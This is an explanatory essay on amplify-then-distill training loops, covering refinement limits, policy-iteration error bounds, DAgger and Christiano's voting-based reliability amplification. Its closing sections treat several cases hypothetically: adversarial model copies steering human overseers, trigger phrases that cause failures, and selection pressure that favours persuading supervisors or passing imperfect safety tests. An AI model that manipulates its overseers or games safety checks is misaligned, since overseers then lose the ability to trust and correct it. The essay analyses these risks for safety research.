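The original model could have reached every attempt in the table by refining for longer. If the original chain is ergodic, its attempts converge to a fixed distribution of solutions, and the trained student approaches the same distribution. Lossless distillation reaches this distribution sooner and with less compute per answer, but it can't move beyond it.

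In the earlier fix/break example, accuracy climbs from 50% towards 75% with repeated refinement. After three exact updates, the student scores 69.6% on its first attempt, which the original model reached on its fourth, and 74.3% on its second. Each refinement now removes 87% of the remaining distance to the limit, compared with 40% before training. Measuring only the strength of refinement would suggest rapid self-improvement, even though the limit is still 75%. If the original model's refinements did more harm than good, exact distillation would make the student's first attempts worse than the original model's.

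Wu and colleagues add a third target that trains the first attempt directly on guidance from a teacher that has seen the second attempt. In the idealised mathematics, this moves the first attempt toward the same limit faster, because the number of original refinements in it grows with the square of the number of updates. With equal weights on the targets, ten updates bring the first attempt to about the level of the original model's 38th attempt on average, compared with the 11th without the third target.

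### How close real training comes

The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open language models, and problems from five mathematics competitions. The percentages below are averages over the five competitions. Comparing the figures in a row shows how much the model gained from changes to its weights and how much it gained from refining its answer ten times when given a problem.

| Model | Untrained, first attempt | Untrained, ten refinements | Trained, first attempt | Trained, ten refinements |
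|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 72.2 |

Training raised first-attempt scores by 4 to 7 points, and refinement then added about 8 more in all three models. After training, the smallest model scored higher on its first attempt than it had with ten refinements before training.

These models trained separately for each competition, on the test questions themselves but without the answers. Each competition had about 30 questions, and training ran for 100 updates of 32 questions each, so every question was used roughly a hundred times. Part of the improvement is therefore specific to those questions. When Wu and colleagues trained the 4B model on one competition and tested it on three others, its first-attempt score rose by 2.4 or 3.1 points, depending on the training competition. The average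 gain was 6.1 points when the model trained on each competition's own questions.

Training also worked better when the current student wrote the solutions shown to the teacher. On the 2026 AIME, the 4B model trained this way scored 72.5% on its first attempt and 83.3% after ten refinements. When the original model wrote all the solutions, the trained model scored 70.8% and 74.4%. The untrained model had reached 76.7% with refinement, so training on a fixed set of solutions improved the first attempt but slightly lowered the score after refinement.

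Actual training was far from lossless. After 100 exact updates, the model's first attempt would be at least as good as the 101st attempt of the original chain, and further refinement would add almost nothing. After the actual training, refinement still added 8 points. Wu and colleagues also estimated the 4B model's fix and break rates on two of the competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, and these rates imply a limit of 65.4% for the original chain. The trained model's first attempts averaged 59.6% on the same two competitions, about halfway from the untrained model's 53.8% to that limit.

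With ten refinements, the trained model averaged 67.4%, two points above the estimated limit. That gap is too small to show that training moved the limit. It amounts to roughly one problem in a set of about 60, and in other versions of the experiment the estimated limits missed the measured accuracy by up to 1.8 points.

### What would move the limit

More rounds and better imitation bring the student closer to the limit but don't change the limit. If distillation were exact, updating the teacher as well wouldn't change it either. A teacher with the newest weights would double the number of original refinements in each step, from one to two, then four, then eight, but they would still lead to the same final distribution. The same holds in Christiano's version if the student takes over splitting questions, because that student is made up only of copies of the person.

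A higher limit requires a different amplification step. In the random-function example, one more second per person makes longer strings reachable. Outside information can also improve how a model splits problems. *D-CORE* (2026) trains a model on its own decompositions of tasks that require software tools, but the model is given a reference solution while it writes them. Having that solution was the most important factor in getting good decompositions.

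Training can also do more than copy. The theorem of Wu and colleagues assumes that nothing learned from one question helps with another. A real network shares its weights across all questions, so a technique learned on one may let it correct an error on another that the original model would have repeated forever. The gains on competitions outside the training set are consistent with this, though they could also come from moving closer to the old limit on those questions.

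An outside checker changes the limit more directly. Suppose that, in the fix/break example, it caught half of the cases where refinement spoils a right answer and restored the original answer. The break rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the limit would rise from 75% to 86%.

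## How much imitation error can the loop tolerate?

Training never copies the amplified student exactly, and errors from one round carry into the next. Reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to act from rewards, has a well-developed theory of how such errors build up. Policy iteration, one of its basic methods since the 1950s, is the same kind of loop.

### Policy iteration

An agent starts in some state, such as a position in a game. It takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. Its policy determines which action it takes in each state. The discount factor *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A reward of 1 counts as *a* if it comes one step later and as *a*² if two steps later.

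The value function gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a), which is 10 for a = 0.9 and 100 for a = 0.99.

Policy iteration alternates between computing a policy's value function and replacing the policy with a greedy one, which picks in each state the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. Scherrer (2007), in *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration*, sets out the standard result that the greedy policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. An agent that takes the greedy action once and then returns to the old policy does no worse than before, because the greedy action is chosen to maximize this return. The same argument applies to each further greedy step, so an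 agent that always follows the greedy policy also does no worse.

If a policy isn't optimal, a better action exists in some state, so the next policy is strictly better. A problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many policies, and none can repeat if each is better than the last. The loop must therefore reach the best policy after a finite number of rounds, whereas the fix/break loop stalled at 75%.

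Large problems have too many states to list, so a program fits a function, such as a neural network, that predicts the value of a state from its features. It can also search H steps ahead before it uses those predictions. The student is the fitted value function together with the greedy policy based on it. The search is the amplification, and refitting the function to the values of the stronger policy is the distillation. AlphaGo Zero and the Hex loop also trained their networks to imitate the moves the search chose.

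### What a small error costs

Suppose the fitted value is wrong by at most d in any state and the search makes no mistakes. The search uses the fitted values only H steps ahead, where discounting shrinks an error of d to a^H × d. An agent comparing two options may overrate the worse one by that much and underrate the better one by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2(a^H)d. The agent chooses again at every step, and over the whole future these losses add up to at most 2(a^H)d/(1 − a).

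Part of the previous round's shortfall also carries over. Call the shortfall s, the gap in value between the student's policy and the best policy in the state where the gap is largest. Then

next s ≤ (a^H)s + 2(a^H)d/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is a map like the one in the fix/break model, with a slope of a^H. Repeating it brings the shortfall to at most

2(a^H)d / ((1 − a)(1 − a^H))

This bound comes from *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). With a = 0.9, d = 0.01 and one step of lookahead, each choice can lose 0.018 in value, each round can add 0.18 to the shortfall, and the long-run shortfall can reach 1.8. An error of 0.1% of the maximum value can therefore lead to a shortfall of up to 18% of that maximum.

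Deeper search lets the loop tolerate more error because it discounts errors in the fitted values more heavily and carries over less of the old shortfall. For a guaranteed shortfall of at most 1 (10% of the maximum), the loop can tolerate a value error of about 0.006 with one step of lookahead, 0.035 with five and 0.093 with ten.

Discounting doesn't shrink errors in the search itself, because they affect the present choice. A search that skips some moves may choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to e, according to its own calculation. This adds e/((1 − a)(1 − a^H)) to the bound, a term that never falls below e/(1 − a) however deep the search goes. In practice e may grow with depth, because a deeper search has more lines to examine and has to skip more of them.

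| Lookahead | Value error of 0.01, a = 0.9 | Search error of 0.01, a = 0.9 | Value error of 0.01, a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 198 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 18.9 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 3.1 |

The last column shows how much harder long tasks are. With a = 0.99 the maximum value is 100, so a bound of 198 guarantees nothing. Ten steps of lookahead almost removed the problem at a = 0.9, but at a = 0.99 they still allow a shortfall of nearly a fifth of the maximum.

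The bound also depends on what the student learns from. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* shows that errors may not shrink from round to round if a program uses search to choose its moves but trains its value function only on the old fitted values. The remedy is to train on the values that the search has already computed for the positions one move ahead.

### Average errors and worst errors

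The error d is the largest error in any state, but ordinary training minimises the average error. In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011) point out that the usual least-squares fit doesn't match what most of the guarantees require. Their method minimises the largest error directly, for value functions that are weighted sums of simple features.

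A large error in a single state can do serious harm even when the average error is low, because the improvement step picks actions with high estimated values. If a fitted value function is accurate in 999,999 states and far too optimistic in one, the greedy policy will lead to that state whenever it is reachable. Some bounds do use average error, but they multiply it by a factor that depends on how strongly the agent's actions can concentrate its visits in a few states. For value iteration, a close relative of policy iteration, Scherrer gives a bound in which this factor can be as large as the square root of the number of states when training minimises squared error weighted equally across states. With a million states, the factor could be 1,000.

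Real loops tolerate more error than these worst cases suggest, for several reasons. An error in a value does harm only if it changes which action looks best. Kandemir shows in *Conservative Policy Iteration* that the greedy policy is optimal once the error in estimating the optimal values falls below a threshold set by the gap between the best policy and the next best. If that gap is 0.5 and a = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.028.

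Farahmand, Precup and colleagues used the same idea in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) to decide what the student should learn most carefully. Their student learns to predict the greedy action directly, as in imitation. It may easily confuse two actions with nearly the same value, but that mistake loses little value. When one action is much better, a mistake loses more but is also less likely. They therefore weighted each training example by the difference in value between the actions, so that the student would use its limited capacity on the choices where a mistake loses the most.

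They also proved that errors in later rounds affect the final policy more than errors in early ones. The same is true of the map above, where with a = 0.9 and five steps of lookahead, only 59% of a shortfall carries over to the next round and about 7% is left after five rounds. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on data and training in the last rounds.

### When value estimates diverge

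All of this assumes that the value error stays below d in every round. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues, 2021) showed that it may not stay below d, because each round's fitted values help produce the next round's training data.

A program can't follow a policy forever to measure its value, so it follows the policy for m steps, called a rollout, adds up the discounted rewards and estimates the rest. In the method that Winnicki and colleagues studied, that estimate comes from searching a further H − 1 steps and using the old fitted values where the search ends. An error in those values is therefore multiplied by a^(m+H−1), where a is the discount factor, before it enters the new training data. This shrinks the error, but the fitting step can enlarge it again.

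The example has two states, and the agent can move to either one at each step. The first state pays slightly more, so the best policy is to stay there. The value function has only one adjustable number, θ. It assigns θ to the first state and 2θ to the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order when values are positive. With one step of lookahead and a positive θ, the agent always moves to the second state.

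Every rollout then ends in the second state, whose old estimate is 2θ, so both states get a training target of 2(a^m)θ plus some rewards. If the rewards are negligible, both states have the same target, t. A least-squares fit of θ and 2θ to t gives a new θ of 3t/5. The second state's value is then 6t/5, which overshoots its target by a fifth.

With a = 0.9 and a rollout of one step, discounting multiplies the old estimate by 0.9 and fitting multiplies it by 1.2, so the estimate grows by 8% per round. After 100 rounds it is more than 2,000 times its original size. With a rollout of two steps, the combined factor is 0.81 × 1.2 = 0.972, so the old error shrinks.

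The number 6/5 is the error magnification of this fitting step, the most by which it can enlarge the largest error in its targets. Winnicki and colleagues proved that the value estimates stay under control for any problem if

a^(m+H−1) × magnification < 1

With a magnification of 6/5, m + H − 1 must be at least 2 for a = 0.9 and at least 19 for a = 0.99. A developer can meet the condition with longer rollouts, deeper search or both. Barely meeting it is of limited use, because the bound on the final shortfall contains the factor 1/(1 − q), where q is the product on the left. That factor is about 36 when q is 0.972, and 1.7 when a ten-step rollout lowers q to 0.42.

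These thresholds apply if each round finds the exact least-squares fit. Programs more often approach it by gradient descent, which reduces the error through a series of small adjustments. The sufficient condition for gradient descent doubles the magnification, which raises the thresholds to 9 and 88. It also requires that each round make enough adjustments and that each adjustment be small enough.

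Estimates can diverge without making the policy worse. The true value of any policy stays between 0 and 1/(1 − a), however large the estimates become. In the two-state example, the agent makes the wrong choice with one step of lookahead whether its estimates diverge or converge. A second step would correct the choice, because the search would then count the first state's higher reward before it reached the fitted values. With a = 0.99 and a one-step rollout, the estimates would still grow by about 18% per round while the agent chose correctly. Eventually they would become so large that rounding errors hid the small difference in reward. Winnicki and colleagues give such numerical instability as a reason to prevent divergence even though the true values are bounded.

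The condition is sufficient in general. The example shows that a loop that violates it can diverge, but many such loops may still work. The proof covers only linear value functions, which are weighted sums of fixed features, whereas neural networks learn their features. Winnicki and colleagues note that some theoretical results approximate networks by linear functions, which might extend their analysis, but they leave this to later work.

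### Copying the teacher in the wrong states

A student that learns actions by imitation trains in the states its teacher visits but has to act in the states its own choices lead to. After one mistake, it may reach a state that the teacher never visited and that it never learned how to handle.

Suppose the student errs with probability ε at each step until its first error, then never recovers, so every later step is also a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this scenario to explain why the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. If ε is 0.001, the student makes about 4.9 mistakes on average in a task of 100 steps and about 18.8 in a task of 200. Doubling the length almost quadruples the mistakes because a first error becomes more likely and more steps can follow it. If the student recovered immediately each time, the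 averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The student first learns from the teacher's demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and for each state the student reached, the teacher records the action the teacher would have taken. The student retrains on these examples together with all the earlier ones, and the process repeats. Over time, the training data comes to cover the situations the student encounters.

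One test of DAgger, which trains a student on situations it gets into itself, used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A student trained only on a human's driving didn't improve with more data, because the human's laps were all similar and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the student hardly ever fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. In a Super Mario game, a student trained only on its teacher's play often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the student had never seen how to get past one from close up. Students trained with DAgger learned to free themselves.

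With DAgger, the expected cost grows in proportion to uTε instead of T²ε, where T is the number of steps and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows linearly with T. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task even for the teacher, u is about as large as T and the cost grows with T² again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, being able to query the teacher doesn't help.

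The error rate ε can also rise because the student has to imitate its teacher in a wider range of states. A small model that can copy a good driver on a clean lap may not have the capacity to also learn how to recover from every mistake.

This method suits an amplify-then-distill loop. Having a human expert correct thousands of a student's attempts is expensive, but here the teacher is the amplified student, a program that can start from any state the student reaches. This is one reason to self-distill on the student's own outputs, which worked better for Wu and colleagues than using a fixed set of solutions. The teacher must still be able to recover from the student's mistakes. If it continues the fault in a half-finished solution, more examples of that kind won't help.

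*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls DAgger a standard method for reducing compounding errors. The paper also describes another approach, in which the robot carries out several actions each time it consults its policy, so a task contains fewer decisions at which the robot can go wrong.

### Does the error have to grow with the square?

The square law takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead asked how large the error would be after training on a given number of demonstrations, and got a more favourable result for ordinary imitation.

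"Is Behavior Cloning All You Need? Understanding Horizon in Imitation Learning" analyses log loss, the standard training objective for language models, which penalises a student for assigning a low probability to what the teacher did. The analysis first assumes that the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly, and that the student uses the same weights at every step. Under these assumptions, more demonstrations reduce the chance that the student departs from the teacher anywhere in the task, and the bound on that chance doesn't get worse as the task gets longer. A departure can lose the student at most the whole reward. The expected loss of reward therefore grows only linearly with the task's length if every step carries a reward, and doesn't grow at all if the total reward is fixed, as when a solved problem earns one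 point.

The proof avoids the problem of unfamiliar states because the student and the teacher pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so an error measured on the teacher's path also applies to the student's.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the student's loss relative to its teacher didn't increase with task length when rewards were scaled to be comparable across lengths. Small text-generation experiments gave broadly similar but less clear results.

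Language models usually choose at random among several plausible continuations, so they don't fit the assumption of a consistent teacher. Foster and colleagues also studied teachers that choose at random, and found that the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length in the worst case if each step carries a reward, but not if the total reward is fixed.

For repeated amplification, the most doubtful assumption is that the student can represent the teacher. If the student can't reproduce the teacher's results in one go, some error per step will remain no matter how many examples it is trained on, and that error may compound over a long task.

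### Small updates

Improving every action at once is risky when the value estimates contain errors. With a value error of 0.01 and a = 0.9, a greedy update can reduce the value of some states by up to 0.18 in a single round. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this with conservative policy iteration. At each step, their new policy takes the proposed policy's action with a small probability w and the old policy's action otherwise.

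The advantage A of the new policy is the average improvement from taking one of its actions and then returning to the old policy, measured in the states that the old policy visits. A positive A doesn't guarantee that a complete switch would help, because the new policy may lead to other states where its choices are bad. If the agent instead follows the new policy with a small probability w at each step, and the old policy otherwise, it rarely strays from the states that the old policy visits. The benefit is proportional to w, but the harm requires the agent to stray and then choose badly again, so for small w it is proportional to w². When A is positive and w is small enough, the benefit is therefore larger than the harm.

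Let R be the largest possible reward, and scale the values so that they also lie between 0 and R. Kakade and Langford proved that giving the new policy a share of w = (1 − a)A/(4R) improves performance by at least A²/(8R). With a = 0.9, R = 1 and A = 0.1, that share is only 0.25% and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125, so safe progress is slow. If the procedure that proposes new policies can miss the best available advantage by up to 0.1, the loop may need up to 7,200 proposals before it stops. For an error of up to 0.01, the limit is 720,000.

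The loop stops when the estimated advantage is too small to distinguish from error. Kakade and Langford call this the "breaking point". It resembles a fixed point, but the loop halts there because further updates might make the policy worse. With high probability, every update before that improves the policy.

The improvement is in average performance from a chosen set of starting states, which may differ from those where the agent will actually start. If the chosen states rarely lead to situations the best policy would encounter, the loop can stop far from the optimum. Kakade and Langford therefore recommend starting from a wide range of states, or from states a good policy is likely to visit.

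Later algorithms have made cautious updates practical for neural networks. In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) trace the idea through TRPO and PPO, two widely used methods that limit how far the policy's action probabilities can move in one update. They point out that the guarantees require accurate values for every action in every state, which a fitted function can't provide in a large problem.

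Cautious updates also conflict with deep search. Eshwar and colleagues report that conservative policy iteration is no longer guaranteed to improve the policy in every round once the lookahead exceeds one step. In chess, for example, a search may recommend giving up a piece for a strong attack, which is worthwhile only if the agent carries out the attack. If a mixture that takes the new policy's move only 1% of the time does give up the piece, it will usually fail to follow with the attack.

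### Guarantees for neural networks

Eshwar and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, Reliable Policy Iteration, which allows full greedy updates but never lets the value estimate exceed the policy's true value. In each round, it considers new estimates that are nowhere lower than the old one and nowhere higher than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Of these, it picks the one furthest from the old estimate.

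The estimate is a lower bound on the policy's performance that can rise but never fall. A new policy may do worse than the last one, but not worse than this bound. The proof holds for neural networks as well as linear functions, if the first estimate is suitably low. The proof doesn't guarantee the best policy, because the bound stops rising when the network can't represent a higher estimate that satisfies the conditions.

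Checking those conditions for every state and action is impossible in a large problem. The practical version instead adds a penalty for violations to the training objective, so the proof no longer applies exactly. In tests on inventory management and small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, the estimates still stayed below the true values, and the method matched or outperformed the usual algorithms. These tasks are far simpler than training a language model.

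*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists the lack of global convergence guarantees as a weakness of reinforcement learning, except in tabular settings, where a program can store a separate value for every state. Rawat adds that proofs often come years after an algorithm succeeds in practice.

Even without a proof, developers can guard against a bad round by testing every student and keeping the best one, as DAgger does. Its guarantee applies to the best student in the series, which isn't always the last, so Ross and colleagues compare all the students on separate validation data before choosing one. A poor final round then wastes some computation but doesn't make the chosen student worse.

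## Do small failure rates grow or shrink from round to round?

Keeping the best student protects a loop only against failures that show up in tests. Tests may miss rare failures, and amplification can make those failures common. Suppose an amplified student splits a question into ten parts, calls the student once for each part, and needs all ten answers to be right. If each call independently fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

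If the next student copies this system exactly, it also fails 9.6% of the time, and ten calls to it will include at least one failure 63% of the time. A lower failure rate at the start only delays this increase. A student that fails once in a million calls reaches the same 63% after six rounds.

Meanwhile the system can become more capable, because ten calls can solve problems that one call can't. Both effects appeared on a small scale in Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's toy tasks.

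The damage depends on how the system combines its calls. If it generates ten complete solutions and a proof checker picks out a correct one, the other nine can fail without harm. Splitting a question into parts doesn't give this protection, because the answer depends on every part.

### Three copies and a vote

In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which combines several copies of an unreliable policy into a more reliable one. He thought a loop based on imitation would need something like it, since reliability would otherwise fall in every round. He pessimistically models each copy as an adversary with probability e and as well-meaning otherwise. A method that can cope with adversaries should also cope with honest mistakes.

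Three copies discuss the question and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes.

The chance that at least two of the three copies are bad is 3e² − 2e³, or about 3e² when e is small, and the vote can't correct these cases. The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3e, and the outcome then depends on whether the two good copies can recognise a good proposal. If they always can, only the cases with two or more bad copies remain, and a failure rate of 1% falls to 0.03%. If they can't tell at all, the system picks the bad proposal one time in three, so the failure rate is 3e × 1/3 = e, the same as without a vote.

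Tasks with many steps are harder to protect, because a good action is often the start of a plan. Suppose three copies are writing a program and each has a different design in mind. If the vote picks one copy's first step and that copy then fails, the other two may not know how to continue. Christiano's answer is that the copies must be able to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

Voting also costs capability. The copies work within a time limit, and they have to spend some of that time arguing and checking each other's proposals. Christiano therefore gave a condition for a loop that uses both kinds of amplification to gain overall:

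Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

Here Δ′ is the capability that one step of capability amplification adds, and R′ is the factor by which it raises the failure rate. Δ is the capability that one step of reliability amplification removes, and R is the factor by which it lowers the failure rate. The condition uses logarithms because the factors multiply over several steps, while the changes in capability add up. Capability amplification must add more capability per unit of log-reliability lost than reliability amplification removes per unit regained.

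For example, suppose capability amplification adds 10 points and makes failures ten times as common, while each vote subtracts 4 points and cuts failures to a third. Undoing the tenfold increase takes log 10/log 3, or about 2.1 votes per round on average. Those votes subtract 8.4 points, so the loop gains 1.6 points per round at constant reliability. If each vote subtracted 5 points, the loop would lose half a point per round. Christiano considered the condition quite plausible but far from certain.

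In the best case, where the vote turns e into 3e², R equals 1/(3e), so it grows as failures become rarer. It is 33 at a failure rate of 1% and 3,333 at 0.01%. The condition therefore always holds once e is small enough.

### The threshold

An idealised calculation shows roughly how small the failure rate must be for it to shrink from round to round. Suppose the amplified student makes ten calls, three copies vote on each, and each copy fails independently with probability e. A majority vote fails with probability about 3e², so the chance that at least one of the ten votes fails is about 30e². Assume for now that distillation adds no failures. The failure rate then shrinks if 30e² is less than e, so e must be below 1/30, or about 3.3%.

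Under the formula 30e², a student that starts with a 1% failure rate goes to 0.3% after one round and 0.027% after two, while a student that starts at 5% goes to 7.5% and then 17%. The formula overstates large failure rates, but the exact calculation also has a threshold, at about 3.5%, below which failure rates shrink and above which they grow. In that calculation, the student that starts at 5% goes to 7%, 13%, 39% and 98% over four rounds.

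Distillation will add some failures of its own. If it adds d in each round, the map becomes

next e = 30e² + d

Setting the next e equal to the current one gives two fixed points, (1 ± √(1 − 120d))/60. The lower one is stable and the upper one is unstable, so a loop that starts below the upper point settles at the lower one. The two points merge when d reaches 1/120, or about 0.8%, and neither exists for larger d.

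| Failures added by distillation per round | Stable failure rate | Rate above which failures grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 3.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.61% | 2.7% |
| 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 1% | none | failures always grow |

The failure rate of a loop just over the limit can stay low for many rounds before it rises sharply. With d = 1% and a student that starts at 1%, a developer watching the first five rounds would see the failure rate drift slowly up to 2.0% and seem to level off. It then reaches 3.5% after nine rounds, 7.3% in the eleventh and 17% in the twelfth.

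The limits get tighter as the system makes more calls. With N calls, each decided by a vote of three, the threshold is 1/(3N) and d must be below 1/(12N), so a system with 100 calls could tolerate less than 0.1% of new failures per round. Larger votes relax the limits, because a vote of five fails only if at least three copies fail. For ten calls, a vote of five raises the threshold to about 11% and the limit on d to roughly 4%, but it requires 50 calls in total instead of 30.

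All these figures assume that good copies always outvote a single bad one and that copies fail independently. Neither assumption is safe.

### When good copies disagree

Computer engineers have long made hardware reliable by running the same calculation on three machines and taking the majority result. This works because a calculation has one correct result, so all the working machines agree. A question such as how to design a program has many good answers, so the good copies may each propose a different one.

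Christiano gives an extreme case with 99 good answers and one bad one. Each copy picks one of the 100 at random, and copies that pick a good answer cannot tell that the other good answers are also good. The bad answer then looks like any other, so no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. To do better, the copies must be able to judge answers other than their own.

The good copies also have to judge proposals very well. Suppose a bad proposal wins with probability q when exactly one copy is bad. Each vote then fails with a probability of about 3qe + 3e², where the second term comes from double failures, and ten votes fail at a rate of about 30qe + 30e². For small e, the first term dominates, so failures shrink only if q is below 1/30. If good copies let through one bad proposal in ten, each call would fail 70% less often, but the ten calls together would still fail about three times as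 often as the student. Repeating the vote, with each group of three acting as a single voter, would reduce failures further, but two levels of voting require nine copies per call and three levels require 27.

A bad copy that is much more capable than the others would be even harder to contain. Christiano compares it to a malicious superintelligence in a discussion with two friendly humans. Even if the humans can reject its proposal, it can steer them towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they can't see. He concludes that the copies must have roughly equal abilities, and suspects that any scheme of this kind has the same requirement.

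### Errors that copies share

Copies of one model have equal abilities, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among three copies can correct a random error by one of them, but not a false belief that the model picked up in training, because all three share it and vote the same way.

Whether copies fail independently also depends on where the failure comes from. If 1% of training runs produce a bad model, three copies of a single model are either all good or all bad, so a vote among them doesn't reduce the failure rate. The calculation would then apply only to three separately trained models, which would require three times as much distillation. Even these might share errors if they learned from the same data.

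A small share of errors common to all three copies is enough to reverse the result. Suppose a fraction c of the student's failures are shared in this way. The vote removes most of the other failures but none of these, so ten calls fail at a rate of at least about 10ce. If c is more than a tenth, the failure rate grows in every round, however low it starts. With a failure rate of 1% and a fifth of failures shared, the next student fails about 2.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% if no failures were shared.

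This assumes that the ten parts of the question fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the chance of at least one failure is lower. If all ten calls always succeed or fail together, neither amplification nor voting changes the 1% failure rate.

A developer can estimate how many failures are shared by asking the model each question twice and checking both answers against the known correct one. If a model fails 1% of the time and its failures are independent, both answers should be wrong on about one question in 10,000. If half of its failures are shared, both will be wrong on about one in 200.

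Voting helps less when some questions are harder than others, just as it does when copies share errors. A model might have a 1% chance of failing on every question, or it might always fail on one question in 100 and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is 1% either way, but a vote of three lowers it to 0.03% in the first case and leaves it at 1% in the second. Voting makes failure more likely on questions where each copy usually fails. If each copy has a 60% chance of failing, a majority of three fails 65% of the time.

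*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyzes repeated sampling in a simple linear model where some inputs are much harder than others. The chance that all k attempts fail falls only as a power of k, rather than exponentially as it would if every input were equally hard. With an exponent of one half, for example, halving the failure rate would take four times as many attempts. More training data raises the exponent, but only up to a limit set by how many very hard inputs there are. Besides being limited to a linear model, the result counts one correct attempt as success, while a majority vote needs more.

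Christiano treats inputs on which most copies fail as a separate problem. He calls the task of making such inputs harder to find security amplification. He imagines a model that fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If the system splits a message into words and gives each copy only a small piece, no copy has to read the phrase. He later added that this method can't work on its own. In *Prize for probable problems*, a discussion Christiano started in 2018, one contributor argued that copies that see only fragments could also find it harder to notice that the whole message is dangerous.

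### Do hidden errors multiply?

In that discussion, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety would fail. Several replies were about errors that build up over many rounds.

One critic argued that if a single mistake at any level can cause an accident, the chance of a mistake must fall from level to level fast enough to keep the total small. A 1% chance at each of 100 levels gives a 63% chance of at least one mistake. If the chance starts at 1% and halves at every level, the total never reaches 2%. In the threshold calculation, a constant d of 0.5% per round is harmless because each new vote removes most of the failures from earlier rounds. The critic's stricter condition applies to mistakes that later rounds don't correct.

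The critic also doubted that a developer could measure the relevant failure rates in advance. As the system becomes more capable, it is given new kinds of questions, and no one can test an early model on questions that only a much later one will be given. Christiano agreed that this was a hard problem, though he thought it looked much easier than the whole problem of making AI safe.

Measuring rare failures is difficult even when the questions stay the same. To be 95% confident that distillation adds new failures at a rate below 1/120, a developer would need about 360 tests with no new failures. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on predicting rare failures, covers those with probabilities below one in a billion, which might not appear even in a billion trials. Such small probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when the inputs change, and an amplify-then-distill loop changes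 the inputs in every round.

Christiano's main reply was that most errors don't matter in this way. A model can guess wrongly about what people want, as long as it treats the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversible. He hoped that models could learn never to make catastrophic mistakes, and that a smarter model could recognise such mistakes in a weaker one, but he called this possibly the riskiest part of his scheme. If he is right, e in the calculations above should count only catastrophic failures, which makes the loop much more likely to start below the threshold. His reply doesn't address catastrophic failures that all the copies share.

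Another entrant, Luca Rade, concentrated on small errors that no copy can identify. Rade granted that reliability amplification works as intended and removes any error that a good copy can identify. The other errors pass the vote, enter the training data and turn up in thousands of copies in the next round. Each new student then imitates a slightly distorted teacher. Nothing keeps the student close to the original aim, because the votes only keep it close to that teacher. Rade compared the process to a random walk that takes thousands of very small steps per round.

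How fast such errors grow depends on how the system uses its copies. A shared flaw spreads when an answer depends on many calls and any one of them can trigger it. The number of copies doesn't matter in itself, because a thousand copies with the same flaw give the same wrong answer to the same question. With ten calls per question, a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 affects about one in 1,000 after one round, one in 100 after two and nearly one in ten after three. By then it would probably be easy to detect from outside, though the copies still couldn't detect it. Errors would grow more slowly in Rade's random walk. If the steps have no preferred direction, the student's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 steps take it only about ten times as far as one.

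Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) gave reasons to expect errors to favour one direction. A person supervising a very capable system has to rely on copies of the model to summarise information and predict results. If the copies share a bias, their summaries will push the person the same way every time, even without any coordination between them. Selection can strengthen the effect. Suppose the person runs several copies and stops as soon as one produces an acceptable plan. Training on those plans favours whatever wins approval quickly, and after a few rounds that may be skill at persuading the person. Any imperfect test of whether a model is still safe creates similar pressure towards models that pass it.

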